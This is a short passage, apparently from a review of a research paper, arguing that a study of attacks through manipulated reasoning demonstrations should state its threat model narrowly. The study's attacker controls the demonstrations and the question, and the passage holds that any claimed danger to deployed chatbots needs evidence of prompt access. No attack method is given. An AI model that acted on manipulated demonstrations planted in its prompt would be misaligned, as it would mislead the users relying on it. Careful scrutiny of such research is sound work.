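If the researchers wanted to study only how models learn, two sentences would be enough:

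To study how models learn from reasoning examples, the experiments give the attacker full control of the demonstrations and the question. They do not test whether anyone could get this control in a deployed product.

The abstract and conclusion would have to stay within the same limit. A paper that makes this disclaimer in its methods and then warns of an urgent danger to commercial chatbots is claiming a risk to deployed systems, so it needs evidence that an attacker could gain access to the prompt.
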